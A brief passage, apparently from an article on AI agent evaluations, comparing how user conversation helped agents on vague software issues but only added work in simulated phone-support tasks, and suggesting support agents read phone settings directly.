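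The models all date from early 2025 or before, so current agents may lose much less. The direction of the result is still worth comparing with the experiments on vague software issues, where talking to a user greatly improved success. Those users had information the agent couldn't get any other way, and the agent could do all the work once it had the answer. In the phone calls, the version without a customer gave the agent the same information and direct control, so the conversation could only add work.

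A real support agent doesn't have that choice, because it can't press the buttons on a customer's phone. A company could still reduce the number of messages by letting the agent read the phone's settings directly, so the customer would only have to make the changes.
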